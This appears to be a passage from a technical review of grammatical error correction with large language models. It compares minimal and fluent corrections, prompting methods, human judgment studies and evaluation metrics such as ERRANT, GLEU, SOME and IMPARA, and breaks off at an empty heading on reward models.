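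In one example from Goto and colleagues, a learner writes that "when the semester start", students "can not get away from" sunshine, beach and travelling. In its ordinary output, Llama 3.1 corrected *start* to *starts* but also changed *can not* to *can't*, inserted *the* before *beach*, switched to American spelling and added irrelevant text. When Goto and colleagues required seven of the eight outputs to agree, only the correction to *starts* remained.

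They call the method majority voting, but they chose the threshold for each dataset on development data, and a simple majority was rarely best. The best threshold was all eight outputs for CWEB-G, which has few errors, six to eight for BEA-2019, and one to three for JFLEG. Changing the threshold can therefore make corrections stricter or freer using the same eight outputs.

Voting works best on texts with few errors. On CWEB-G, it raised Llama's F0.5 from 23 to 37, although recall fell from 62% to 33%. On a German learner corpus with many errors, it lowered the F0.5 of all three models tested. On JFLEG, it slightly raised Gemma's and Qwen's GLEU scores but lowered their F0.5 by about 2 points. Voting also takes several times as much computation, although the gains levelled off at about four outputs on BEA-2019 and eight on CWEB-G.

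Choosing the whole output that agreed best with the others raised Qwen's F0.5 on BEA-2019 from 56.3 to 66.2, and voting on edits added another 2.5 points. Choosing a whole output didn't help Gemma or Llama, probably because every candidate contained some over-correction.

Agreement between outputs is also an imperfect sign that an edit is valid. Goto and colleagues found that more frequent edits were more likely to match the reference, but when an error has several valid corrections, the outputs can be divided among them. Suppose four outputs change *a day habit* to *a daily habit* and four change it to *an everyday habit*. All eight correct the error, but neither correction reaches a threshold of seven, so the error stays.

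### Over-correcting on purpose

Park and colleagues addressed the opposite problem, that small fine-tuned models miss too many errors. They took the prompt that Fang and colleagues used for ChatGPT, removed the request to preserve the sentence structure, and told GPT-3.5 to "find as many errors as you can". This raised recall on the BEA-2019 development set from 52% to 55% and lowered precision from 53% to 48%.

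A small T5 model then received the source and GPT-3.5's version and wrote the final correction. Park and colleagues trained it on two kinds of target output. One was the human reference, which includes corrections that GPT-3.5 missed. The other kept GPT-3.5's edits where they matched the reference and restored the source everywhere else, so T5 learned from it only to undo bad edits.

| T5's training answers | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
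|---|---|---|---|
| References only | 73.9 | 69.7 | 73.0 |
| Restored versions only | 78.2 | 63.4 | 74.7 |
| Both, mixed | 78.0 | 67.8 | 75.7 |

With both kinds of answer, T5 kept nearly all of GPT-3.5's 69% recall on the BEA-2019 test set and raised precision by 26 points. This is a good result for a small model, but Staruch and colleagues' 9B model has slightly higher precision and recall without needing a second model. On CoNLL-2014, the two-step system scores 65.1, about 4 points below the 9B model.

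Park and colleagues also tried GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 Turbo as the filter. They gave these models the source, the over-corrected version and a more cautious one, with the changes marked, but precision fell further. Newer models may do better, since they follow minimal-edit instructions more closely.

### How much of the gap comes from the instructions?

With a plain prompt, Gemini 3.1-Pro and GPT-5.4 trailed the best fine-tuned model on CoNLL-2014 by 22 points. Karpo and Chernodub's prompts reduced this to 3 and 5 points without changing the models:

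| Model | Plain prompt | Rule, examples and error types, in batches | Optimised prompt, in batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 48.3 | 62.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.8 | 66.0 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.2 | 64.0 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 52.0 | 65.8 | 65.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.7 | 60.9 | 64.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.3 | 64.8 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.1 | 55.0 | 59.8 |
| *Best fine-tuned single model cited* | *70.3* | | |

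Optimised prompts narrowed the spread among the six commercial models from almost 13 points to less than 3. The models' scores with the plain prompt probably differed mainly because of how broadly they interpreted "correct this sentence". A new prompt should not have narrowed the spread so much if the main difference had been knowledge of English grammar. Gemini's results on BEA-2019 support this explanation. Its precision and recall imply that the better prompts removed more than three quarters of the edits that didn't match the reference corrections, but only about a tenth of those that did.

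Karpo and Chernodub also cite a simpler test by Türker and Eryiğit (2026). In that test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 67.1 on CoNLL-2014 with a minimal-edit instruction and no examples, the same as Gemini with its optimised prompt. Much of the gap on this benchmark therefore seems to come from which standard the model was told to follow.

With the same instruction, however, Sonnet 4.5 scored only 64.9 on BEA-2019, almost 14 points below the best fine-tuned model. The longer prompts that did better there also describe the habits of particular annotators. Claude's prompt, for example, includes a rule to replace the comma in a comma splice with a full stop, although a semicolon would be just as minimal. This prompt raised Sonnet 4.6's score on BEA-2019 by about a point but slightly lowered it on CoNLL-2014, which suggests that some of its rules fit only the BEA-2019 annotators. Gemini's plainer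 rules improved its scores on both benchmarks.

Instructions also do less for weaker models. Qwen3-8B's best CoNLL-2014 score is about 10 points below that of Liang and colleagues' fine-tuned Mistral, a model of similar size. When Qwen received the prompt written for Gemini, it made only 7% of the reference edits on the BEA-2019 development set. Even strong models may have trouble in other languages. In Ukrainian, GPT-5.4 with detailed rules still had precision 20 points lower than the winning fine-tuned system.

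The commercial models may also have scored high because they saw the benchmarks in training. All of CoNLL-2014 is public, as are the training and development parts of BEA-2019, although the BEA-2019 test references are hidden. Exposure alone can't explain the improvement, because the same models scored much lower with the plain prompt. But a model that has already seen these annotators' corrections may need only a few examples to imitate them. Ruling this out would require testing the models on newly written texts with minimal references.

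Karpo and Chernodub acknowledge this problem and the lack of a human evaluation. Their results therefore don't show how many of the edits Gemini stopped making were harmful and how many would have improved the text.

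## Do human judges prefer fluent rewrites?

When people compare several corrections of the same sentence, they tend to rank fluent versions above minimal ones, and in two studies they placed GPT models above human correctors. But most of the studies are small, and in most of them the judges give a single verdict on the whole sentence, which can hide a change of meaning.

Six studies provide most of the evidence. *Evaluation of really good grammatical error correction* (Östling, Gillholm and colleagues, 2023) used sentences by learners of Swedish. The other five used sentences from the English benchmarks. One of these, *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (Ryu, Jo and colleagues, 2026), compared people's preferences with those of LLM judges.

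| Study | Judges | Material | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2016 | Crowd workers, two per sentence | 300 CoNLL-2014 sentences, six versions each | Rank by grammaticality and preservation of meaning |
| Napoles and colleagues, 2017 | Two of the three authors | 150 JFLEG sentences, six versions each | Rank the versions |
| Coyne and colleagues, 2023 | Crowd workers, three per comparison | 200 sentences from BEA-2019 and JFLEG, five versions each | Score from 0 to 10 for preserved meaning and natural wording |
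| Östling and colleagues, 2023 | One of the authors, after a pilot with two | 192 Swedish sentences, five versions each | Edit to native level, then rate three qualities |
| Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024 | Three native speakers | 200 sets of up to five CoNLL-2014 outputs | Rank whole sentences, and separately judge single edits |
| Ryu and colleagues, 2026 | Four annotators | 100 pairs of corrections | Choose the better one |

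### Minimal and fluent versions of the same sentences

The 2016 ranking is the most direct test because the same people had corrected the same sentences under both standards. Sakaguchi and colleagues asked judges to compare the experts' and crowd workers' minimal and fluent versions, one of the official CoNLL-2014 corrections, and the uncorrected source. When two versions were equally well formed but only one kept the source's meaning, judges had to rank that one higher.

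The researchers combined the 600 rankings using TrueSkill, which assumes that each type of correction has an average quality and estimates it from how often that type beats each of the others. Only the differences between scores matter. The researchers repeated the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the data and treated two types as tied if their ranges of ranks overlapped. The numbers of changes in the last column are approximate.

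| Version | Score | Changes per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, fluent | 1.164 (tied for first) | 4 |
| Crowd workers, fluent | 0.976 (tied for first) | 7 |
| Official CoNLL-2014 | 0.540 | between 2 and 4 |
| Expert, minimal | 0.265 | 2 |
| Crowd workers, minimal | −0.020 | 2 |
| Uncorrected source | −2.925 | 0 |

Judges clearly preferred the fluent versions, but most of the improvement on this scale came from fixing the grammar. The experts' minimal corrections scored 3.2 points higher than the source, and their fluent versions added only another 0.9.

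The judges also didn't give higher scores for more rewriting. The crowd workers' fluent versions had nearly twice as many changes as the experts' but scored no higher. Some of them strayed far from the source, but either these were too rare to lower the average much, or the judges often didn't mark them down.

Sakaguchi and colleagues deliberately left "grammaticality" undefined, because a definition could have favoured one of the standards. The judges used their own understanding of the word, and many people probably call a sentence grammatical if it sounds right. The ranking therefore shows which versions native speakers like best by their own criteria, but not that they found the minimal corrections ungrammatical. Fluent rewrites are meant to sound natural to native speakers, so a preference for them is partly to be expected.

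The three experts were also the paper's authors and were arguing for fluency, so they may have taken more care over their fluent versions. This is unlikely to explain the result, because the crowd workers had no stake in the argument and their fluent versions still beat their minimal ones by 1.0 point, about the same margin as the experts'. The authors also graded the test that the judges had to pass, which could have favoured judges who shared their taste.

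### Judging sentences and judging edits

Judges may overlook individual mistakes in a sentence because it reads smoothly. The SEEDA dataset can be used to check for this, because Kobayashi and colleagues had the same three people judge the same outputs in two ways. The outputs came from GPT-3.5 and 11 specialised neural systems. The dataset also includes the source sentences and the experts' minimal and fluent corrections from 2016. The sampling favoured sentences for which the outputs differed.

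For the sentence-based ranking, a judge read the surrounding text and put up to five versions in order, with ties allowed. Each judge decided what made a sentence good. The edit-based procedure is more elaborate:

1. The judge marks the errors in the source, using ERRANT's 25 error types as a guide.
2. ERRANT extracts the edits from each output, and the judge decides whether they would apply each edit to improve the source. Edits that depend on each other count only if the output contains all of them.
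3. The judge decides whether each edit corrects one of the errors marked in the first step.
4. The researchers calculate an F0.5 score from these decisions and rank the outputs by it.

This F0.5 needs no reference, so a good edit doesn't count as false just because an annotator chose different words. Kobayashi and colleagues then combined the rankings with TrueSkill. Some of their results are below, with the range of possible ranks out of 15 in brackets.

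| Version | Whole sentences | Single edits |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, fluent | 0.992 (1) | 0.679 (1) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.743 (2) | 0.583 (2) |
| T5, a specialised system | 0.179 (3–4) | 0.097 (4–6) |
| TransGEC, a specialised system | 0.175 (3–4) | 0.173 (3) |
| Expert, minimal | 0.067 (5–6) | 0.078 (4–7) |
| Uncorrected source | −0.992 (15) | −0.797 (15) |

The fluent corrections and GPT-3.5 rank first and second by both methods, well ahead of everything else. The judges also approved of the individual edits, so a general impression of smoothness can't fully explain the ranking.

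The edit-based procedure does not test the minimal standard, though, because judges decide whether an edit would improve the source, not whether the source needs it. If a judge prefers *perspective* to *scope*, the edit is valid, even though the original word breaks no rule. A system loses marks for harmful or pointless changes but not for optional improvements.

Fluency also matters more relative to grammar in SEEDA than it did in 2016. In the sentence-based ranking, the experts' fluent corrections score 0.93 points higher than their minimal ones, which score 1.06 points higher than the source. This may be because the sampled sentences were ones that produced varied outputs, and such sentences probably leave more room for rewriting.

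SEEDA reuses the human corrections from 2016, so it confirms the earlier result with new judges but the same correctors. GPT-3.5 provides more independent evidence. The version used, text-davinci-003, received two example corrections, following Coyne and colleagues, who found that GPT models often edited extensively with their prompt. But the model is several generations old, and newer models may write better or change more, so we can't assume they would also place second.

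### How far the judges agree

The three SEEDA judges often disagreed about particular sentences. Cohen's kappa between judges was 0.41 for whole sentences and 0.28 for edits. When a judge saw the same material twice, kappa was 0.71 for whole sentences and 0.61 for edits. The judges were fairly consistent with themselves, so much of the disagreement must come from different tastes or habits. For example, one judge declared a tie in 29% of the comparisons between whole sentences and another in only 2%.

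The same judge also reached different conclusions about a sentence depending on the method, with an average kappa of 0.36 between the two. But when Kobayashi and colleagues compared the resulting rankings of systems, kappa rose to 0.83, because differences over single sentences largely cancel out in an average. The rankings are therefore good evidence of which system people prefer overall, but weak evidence of which correction of a given sentence is best.

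One of their examples comes from an essay about hereditary disease. The learner's question begins "Do one who suffered from this disease" and ends "keep it a secret of infrom their relatives?" Output A changes the beginning to "Should someone who suffered" and the ending to "a secret or inform their relatives". Output B begins "Does someone who suffers" and ends "a secret from their relatives", dropping the idea of informing anyone.

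The judge accepted every edit in both outputs, so they tied for first in the edit-based ranking. In the sentence-based ranking, A was still first, but B was fifth and last. Kobayashi and colleagues take this to mean that valid edits can add up to a sentence that lacks fluency and naturalness in context. But B is fluent by itself, and it more likely ranked last because it no longer contains the choice the writer was asking about, between keeping the disease secret and telling the family. If so, the judge marked B down for its meaning rather than its fluency, and noticed the problem only when ranking whole sentences.

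Agreement was no better in an earlier set of rankings. Sakaguchi and colleagues had crowd workers rank the outputs of the 2014 systems. Kappa between the workers was 0.29, the same as between experts who had done a similar task. Yet the two groups ranked the systems very similarly overall.

### GPT models against human references

Coyne and colleagues included human references in their comparison, along with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a specialised system for each benchmark. They took 100 sentences from BEA-2019 and 100 from JFLEG, leaving out those with fewer than ten words or punctuation marks. The average ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, were:

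| Version | BEA-2019 | JFLEG |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Specialised system | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Human reference | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The difference between the two GPT models is not statistically significant. Both beat the references on JFLEG as well as BEA-2019, although JFLEG's annotators were supposed to make sentences sound natural. This fits the earlier finding that those annotators edited conservatively and left many awkward phrases in place.

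In one BEA-2019 sentence, a learner mentions "a trip that I have recently been to and the place is Agra". The human reference changes this to a trip "that I have recently been on and the place I visited was Agra", and the judges gave it 3.7 out of 10. GPT-4 wrote "This reminds me of a recent trip I took to Agra", which scored 10.

The preference was less uniform than the averages suggest. Coyne and colleagues also counted the sentences where the scores differed by more than two points. On JFLEG, the GPT models scored higher on 24 of these and the human references on 10. On BEA-2019, the minimal-edit benchmark, the models scored higher on 14 and the references on 13.

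A human reference could score higher than GPT-4's correction because it edited more. One learner wrote "By the time up everyone should be gathered up". The human correction, which begins "When the time is up", scored 9.3. GPT-4 added a comma after the first *up* and removed the second, but left the faulty opening, and scored 3.3.

The newest figures come from Ryu and colleagues, who used the preferences of three LLM judges to train a metric called SURE. To check those preferences, four people judged 100 pairs of corrections. The researchers counted a human preference only if at least three of the four people chose the same correction, which happened for 50 pairs. When one of those 50 pairs contained a rewrite and another kind of correction, people chose the rewrite 83.3% of the time and the LLMs chose it 66.7% of the time.

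These percentages rest on very few cases. People agreed with the LLMs in seven of the eight cases where the LLMs had preferred the rewrite. If eight cases make up 66.7%, there were 12 in total, and people chose the rewrite in 10 of them. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate at which people prefer the rewrite runs from about 52% to 98%. The figure also excludes every pair on which people were divided.

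The alternatives to the rewrites weren't always minimal corrections. They included human references, system outputs and corrections by GPT-4o. In their "minimal-edit" prompt, Ryu and colleagues only told GPT-4o to "Correct the following sentence", and other experiments have shown that such an instruction doesn't limit a model to small changes. Every source sentence had at least two errors, so a rewrite had more to improve than usual.

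The LLM judges' preference for rewrites depended heavily on the alternative. In SURE's training data, they preferred rewrites to "fluency edits" by 518 to 28, but to "minimal edits" by only 601 to 560. The human result doesn't separate these two comparisons. If people follow the same pattern, much of their preference for rewrites could come from comparisons with fluency edits rather than minimal edits.

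### Fluent sentences with a changed meaning

Judges may reward a correction that makes sense even if it adds something the writer didn't say. In another sentence from Coyne and colleagues, a learner prefers driving because you carry more things "in your own car than travelling by car". The human reference left this odd comparison almost unchanged and scored 4. GPT-4 replaced "travelling by car" with "when traveling by public transportation" and scored 9. Its guess is probably right, but the learner never mentioned public transport.

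A sentence fragment from the same study leaves more room for invention: "If the film doesn't arrive on time, it immediately." GPT-3.5 added "will be cancelled" and scored 9.7, while GPT-4 added "will be shown" and scored 4. Judges were told to consider the original meaning, but neither verb is in the source, so they could only compare how plausible the two guesses sounded. Coyne and colleagues suggest that a writing program could instead point out the missing verb and let the writer fill it in.

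The 2017 JFLEG ranking shows that a system can beat other systems even if it often gets the meaning wrong. Napoles and colleagues ranked the outputs of four systems, a human correction and the source. The human corrections won easily, with a TrueSkill score of 2.60, but the systems were too weak for this to test the two standards. The top system, a neural one from the University of Cambridge, scored 0.21 and changed the meaning of 15 sentences in a sample of 100. For example, it turned "First, advertissment make me to buy some thing unplanly" into "First, please let me buy something bad." It made up for such failures by correcting more errors elsewhere.

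Östling and colleagues measured meaning separately. They chose 64 sentences from each of three broad proficiency levels. The corrections came from Granska (a mostly rule-based system), a neural system, GPT-3 and two human correctors. One corrector had to make each sentence fluent while staying as close as possible to the original, and the other could change as much as necessary to find the most idiomatic wording.

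The annotator first edited each correction, with as few changes as possible, until it read like a native writer's sentence. The annotation program then displayed an existing minimal correction by someone who had seen the learner's whole text. If the edited sentence didn't match the minimal correction's meaning, the annotator had to try again. After that, the annotator rated the unedited version of the correction from 1 to 4 for each quality. The last column shows how much the annotator changed, measured as a character-by-character distance and adjusted for length.

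| Correction | Grammaticality | Fluency | Meaning | Moderate or substantial change of meaning | Editing still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granska | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 24 of 192 | 0.126 |
| Neural system | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 32 of 192 | 0.113 |
| GPT-3 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 28 of 192 | 0.076 |
| Human, fluent but close | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4 of 192 | 0.034 |
| Human, free | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 5 of 192 | 0.029 |

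GPT-3 came close to the humans in grammar and fluency, but it changed the meaning at least moderately in 15% of sentences, compared with 2–3% for the humans. The older systems changed the meaning about as often, so rewriting isn't the only cause. But a reader is less likely to suspect a mistake in a sentence that reads well. GPT-3's output also needed more than twice as much further editing as the human versions.

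The comparison was somewhat unfair to the systems, which saw only isolated sentences, while both humans started from the minimal correction that served as the standard for meaning. Östling and colleagues found that eight of GPT-3's 28 failures involved sentences that needed more context to interpret. Even without those eight, GPT-3 has at least four times as many failures as either human. The ratings come from one person, although two annotators had agreed well in the second pilot round, with weighted kappas of 0.71 to 0.84 on ten sentences. The GPT-3 model, text-davinci-002, is even older than the one in SEEDA.

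### Where restraint did as well or better

The Swedish study also compares two human corrections, one close to the learner's wording and one freer. Both received the same average ratings for grammar and fluency. The closer version had exactly the intended meaning in 176 sentences and the freer one in 160, mostly because the freer version had more minor differences in meaning. The freer version needed slightly less further editing. The comparison isn't exact because a different person wrote each version, but it agrees with the 2016 ranking, where rewrites with seven changes per sentence ranked no higher than those with four. People seem to want a sentence to sound natural but not to value rewriting beyond that point.

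Judges also prefer no correction to a bad one. In 2015, Roman Grundkiewicz and colleagues had people rank the 12 systems from the CoNLL-2014 competition along with the uncorrected source. In Kobayashi and colleagues' version of the ranking, the source comes tenth out of 13 and clearly beats two systems. According to Östling and colleagues, the metric that agreed best with those judges was a version of M2 with β = 0.18, in which one unmatched edit counts as much as about 31 missed ones. By contrast, all the neural systems in SEEDA beat the source. The earlier judges were probably cautious because the systems made many wrong edits, and their caution doesn't imply that they would reject good optional ones.

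None of the six studies found an overall preference for minimal corrections over fluent ones. However, only the 2016 ranking and SEEDA directly compared human corrections made under the two standards, and both used the same experts' corrections.

### The writer's purpose

In these rankings, the judges mostly compared finished sentences without knowing what the writer wanted from a correction. Their verdict can also depend on the question they are asked. In the study by Fang and colleagues, three students rated ChatGPT's corrections the most fluent but also found that it over-corrected the most. A single ranking would have had to combine those two judgments.

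Coyne and colleagues acknowledge that their judges tended to prefer extensive rewrites and that learners may find minimal edits easier to understand. They don't consider the low-scoring reference for the Agra sentence a mistake, because minimal edits are common in BEA-2019. A learner who compares that reference with the source can see that the preposition before "a trip" should be *on*, not *to*. GPT-4's version sounds much better, but it removes the phrase that contained the error. Someone choosing the best sentence has no reason to credit the reference for keeping that phrase.

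## Which metrics rank corrections as human judges do?

Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with human judgments, a procedure called *meta-evaluation*. *gec-metrics* describes two forms of it.

In *system-level* meta-evaluation, the metric and the judges each give every system one overall score, and researchers calculate the correlation between the two lists. Pearson's r measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. Spearman's ρ uses only the ranks:

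ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. Both measures run from 1 (perfect agreement) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order).

In *sentence-level* meta-evaluation, researchers take two corrections of the same sentence and check whether the metric gives a higher score to the one the judge preferred. They report either accuracy or Kendall's τ, which is the number of agreements minus disagreements, divided by their total. A metric that ranks systems well can still misrank the corrections of many sentences.

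### The systems of 2014

The first human ranking widely used to evaluate metrics was Grundkiewicz and colleagues' 2015 ranking of the CoNLL-2014 systems. M2 had a moderate positive correlation with it. Napoles and colleagues made a similar ranking that year and found that GLEU correlated better with human judgments than M2 did. According to Kobayashi and colleagues, Chollampatt and Ng applied significance tests to the Grundkiewicz ranking in 2018 and found no clear difference between the two metrics.

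Sakaguchi and colleagues (2016) tested combinations of metrics and references. GLEU with the experts' two fluent corrections as references correlated best with human rankings (Spearman 0.819). This result supported their case for fluent references but didn't show how metrics score fluent outputs, because the 2014 systems made few changes, many of them wrong.

### How two fluent outputs reversed the results

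Kobayashi and colleagues used SEEDA to repeat the test with newer systems. Their basic comparison has 12 versions of the text, 11 from specialised neural systems and one with the experts' minimal corrections. They then added the uncorrected source, the two most fluent versions (the experts' fluent corrections and GPT-3.5's output), or all three. The table gives the Pearson correlations of M2 and ERRANT with human judgments of single edits, and of the other metrics with human judgments of whole sentences.

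| Versions compared | M2 | ERRANT | GLEU | SOME | IMPARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic 12 | 0.791 | 0.697 | 0.847 | 0.892 | 0.911 |
| Basic 12 and the source | 0.928 | 0.925 | 0.957 | 0.965 | 0.975 |
| Basic 12 and the two fluent versions | −0.239 | −0.502 | −0.039 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| All 15 | 0.566 | 0.404 | 0.453 | 0.947 | 0.934 |

SOME and IMPARA are *reference-free* metrics, which score an output using only the source and the output itself. They are the only two in the table whose rankings still agree with the judges' when the fluent versions are included.

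Two of the 14 versions can have such a large effect because the judges scored them far above the rest. In the edit-based ranking, they account for about 69% of the variance in the human scores. If a metric scores both low, Pearson's r can turn negative even if the metric orders the others fairly well. The source raises r because judges and metrics both rank it last.

Spearman's ρ is less sensitive to outliers, but it falls too. In a test by Ryu and colleagues, ERRANT ranked the expert fluent corrections last of 14 and GPT-3.5 12th, although the judges had put them first and second. Those two mistakes alone lower ρ by 0.59. The problem isn't limited to rewriting, since ERRANT also ranked the experts' minimal corrections 13th, although the judges had put them fifth.

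Correlations based on so few systems are also imprecise. A rough 95% confidence interval for ERRANT's 0.697 runs from 0.2 to 0.9, so the difference between ERRANT and M2 in the first row means little. The uncertainty is greater when the systems are close in quality. Kobayashi and colleagues recalculated the correlations for groups of four systems that were adjacent in the human ranking, and M2, ERRANT and GLEU often had no correlation or a negative correlation with the human judgements.

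### Why papers report different figures for the same metric

Kobayashi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.697 for ERRANT, while Ryu and colleagues report 0.386 for the same metric and the same 12 versions. The most likely reason is that they used different references. Goto and colleagues point out that SEEDA doesn't include any, so each team has to choose its own.

*Rethinking Evaluation Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2025) reports 0.689 for ERRANT. Its standard results for SOME, IMPARA and Scribendi, which need no references, match Ryu and colleagues' to three decimal places. Only the metrics that use references differ, which suggests that the two papers used different references. This can't be confirmed because Ryu and colleagues don't specify theirs.

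The choice of references can have a large effect. In the 2026 tests by Goto and colleagues, ERRANT's Spearman correlation for the 12 versions was 0.895 when it used the official CoNLL-2014 references, 0.804 with an expert's minimal corrections and 0.720 with the crowd workers' minimal corrections.

Reported accuracy can also depend on how a paper treats ties. ERRANT's sentence-level accuracy against the whole-sentence judgments is 50% in Kobayashi and colleagues' paper but 59% in *gec-metrics*. Kendall's τ is 0.189 in both, so the difference probably comes from pairs to which ERRANT gave equal scores. Kobayashi and colleagues seem to count these pairs as wrong, while *gec-metrics* seems to leave them out.

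Some metrics also have no official software. Three teams each had to write their own version of Scribendi, so their papers report different correlations with the 2015 human ranking (0.951, 0.303 and 0.890). For all these reasons, it is safer to compare metrics within one paper than across papers.

### Fluent references help GLEU more than ERRANT

If the references are the problem, adding more of them should help. Kobayashi and colleagues added 11 sets of minimal corrections and then three sets of fluent ones. These are the Pearson correlations with the two fluent versions included in the comparison:

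| References | M2 | ERRANT | GLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.239 | −0.502 | −0.039 |
| With 11 minimal sets added | −0.172 | −0.462 | 0.236 |
| With three fluent sets added as well | −0.149 | −0.460 | 0.275 |

GLEU improved most, but mainly because of the minimal references. The paper also reports that the fluent references raised GLEU's sentence-level accuracy from 66% to 73%. That gain is doubtful because accuracy over all 15 versions stayed at 68%.

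Using only fluent references has a much larger effect. When Goto and colleagues scored the same 14 versions against the crowd workers' fluent corrections instead of the official references, GLEU's Spearman correlation rose from 0.486 to 0.921 and ERRANT's rose from 0.231 to 0.508. They combined scores the same way in both cases. The 2016 advice to pair GLEU with fluent references therefore still works with newer systems.

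GLEU benefits more because it rewards partial matches, which are common in rewrites, while ERRANT requires identical edits. Suppose the reference replaces *distance* with *closer* and the system replaces it with *closer together*. If ERRANT treats each replacement as one edit, the two edits don't match and the system gets no credit. GLEU still gives credit for *closer* and for any longer matching word sequences that include it.

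ERRANT uses only the most favourable reference, so adding a fluent reference has no effect unless it matches the output better than all the minimal references do. That is unlikely when a sentence has many possible rewrites.

### Learning from human ratings or from corrected text

SOME and IMPARA avoid the problem of missing references by estimating quality with BERT, an older and fairly small language model. The two metrics are trained on different data.

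SOME uses three versions of BERT trained on human ratings, one each for grammaticality, fluency and preservation of meaning. Its score is a weighted sum of their outputs.

Training IMPARA requires only pairs of faulty and corrected sentences. Its developers removed edits from the corrections one at a time and measured how much each removal changed BERT's representation of the sentence. They used these differences to create pairs of better and worse corrections, then trained a second model on those pairs to estimate quality. IMPARA also checks that the output is similar enough to the source, to guard against changes of meaning.

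SOME and IMPARA both do well at sentence level. Against SEEDA's whole-sentence judgments, with the fluent versions included, SOME's accuracy is 76% and IMPARA's is 74%, compared with 61% for GLEU.

Ryu and colleagues' breakdown by system type shows that most of SOME's advantage over ERRANT comes from comparisons that involve a free rewrite. When one system in a pair rewrote freely and the other was conventional, SOME agreed with the edit-based judgments 67% of the time and ERRANT 40%. When both systems were conventional, the figures were 56% and 54%, so someone choosing between two conventional systems would gain little by using SOME instead of ERRANT.

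### Language models as judges

An LLM can also act as the judge. In *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluator for Grammatical Error Correction*, Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024) gave LLMs several corrections at once and asked them to score each from 1 to 5. The LLMs saw either whole sentences or lists of edits. The table shows Pearson correlations with the edit-based human ranking when the LLMs judged whole sentences.

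| Judge | Basic 12 versions | With the two fluent versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (13B) | 0.534 | 0.161 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.878 | 0.302 |
| GPT-4 | 0.960 | 0.967 |

GPT-3.5's scores agreed with human judgments of conventional systems but not of fluent rewrites. The smaller models tended not to give extreme scores, which may be why they didn't rate the rewrites far enough above the rest.

GPT-4's agreement with human judges also depended on the wording of the prompt. At sentence level, its τ on the basic 12 versions was 0.595 with a general prompt, 0.615 with one that emphasised grammaticality, 0.626 with one that emphasised preserved meaning and 0.662 with one that emphasised fluency. The grammaticality and fluency prompts differed by a single word. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that people also prioritise fluency when they compare good corrections.

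These results don't hold for all models and systems. *gec-metrics* tests GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5 as judges of whole sentences. On SEEDA's basic set of 12 versions, their correlations with the edit-based ranking were about 0.9. On the 2014 systems, their correlations were −0.07, −0.21 and −0.25, while SOME and IMPARA both reached 0.96. LLM judges may weigh bad edits differently from the cautious human judges of 2015, but the paper doesn't test this.

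### Combining scores as people do

Human rankings come from many separate comparisons that each count once, but most metrics don't combine results this way. ERRANT normally pools the edits of the whole test set before calculating F0.5, so a sentence with ten edits affects the result far more than a sentence with one. SOME and IMPARA average their scores, so a large difference on one sentence can outweigh small differences on several others.

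Goto and colleagues kept the metrics but changed how they combined the scores. For each sentence, they compared every pair of systems and recorded only which system scored higher. They then entered these results into TrueSkill, the rating method that produced SEEDA's human ranking. The table shows some of the Pearson correlations before and after the change.

| Metric | Human judgments | Basic 12 versions | With the two fluent versions |
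|---|---|---|---|
| ERRANT | Single edits | 0.689 → 0.881 | −0.507 → −0.374 |
| GLEU | Whole sentences | 0.886 → 0.863 | 0.155 → 0.017 |
| SOME | Whole sentences | 0.892 → 0.932 | 0.931 → 0.971 |
| IMPARA | Whole sentences | 0.916 → 0.939 | 0.887 → 0.975 |

Combining the scores differently made ERRANT much better at ranking conventional systems, so pooling had made it look worse than it was. But its correlation with human rankings was still negative when the fluent versions were included, because changing how scores are combined can't help if the metric scores the wrong sentence higher. GLEU got slightly worse, and Goto and colleagues suggest this is because n-grams correspond to neither of the units that people judge.

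To use the method, researchers need the outputs of every system they want to compare, because published scores aren't enough. Developers also can't tell from the resulting ranking whether a system has low precision or low recall, so they still need the ordinary ERRANT scores.

### Partial credit for similar edits

UOT-ERRANT, the 2026 metric that gives partial credit for similar edits, changes how a system's edits are matched to the reference edits. It represents each edit as a *vector* (a list of numbers) and weights the edit by the vector's length, which indicates how much the edit changes the sentence. It then transfers weight from the system's edits to the reference edits, with a penalty that increases with the distance between their vectors. Transferred weight counts as true positives, weight left with the system's edits as false positives, and weight missing from the reference edits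 as false negatives.

In one example, the source contains "may suffer the pain in the entire life". The reference changes this to "may suffer their entire life", and the system changes it to "may suffer pain throughout their life". Both also change *are* to *is* elsewhere in the sentence. ERRANT credits the system only for that edit. UOT-ERRANT also gives some credit for deleting *the* and inserting *their*, because the reference has similar edits.

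With the crowd workers' fluent references, UOT-ERRANT's Spearman correlation for the 14 versions is 0.851, compared with 0.508 for ERRANT and 0.921 for GLEU. The result depends on the language model that produces the vectors. Goto and colleagues got 0.543 with one alternative model and 0.960 with another. UOT-ERRANT's main advantage over GLEU is that it still gives developers precision, recall and a list of which edits correspond.

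The method takes about eight times as long as ERRANT. JELV, which checks whether unmatched edits are valid, also keeps a high correlation (0.946 in Ryu and colleagues' tests) when the comparison includes fluent versions. So a metric can use references and still rank rewrites well, provided it doesn't require identical edits.

### Reward models

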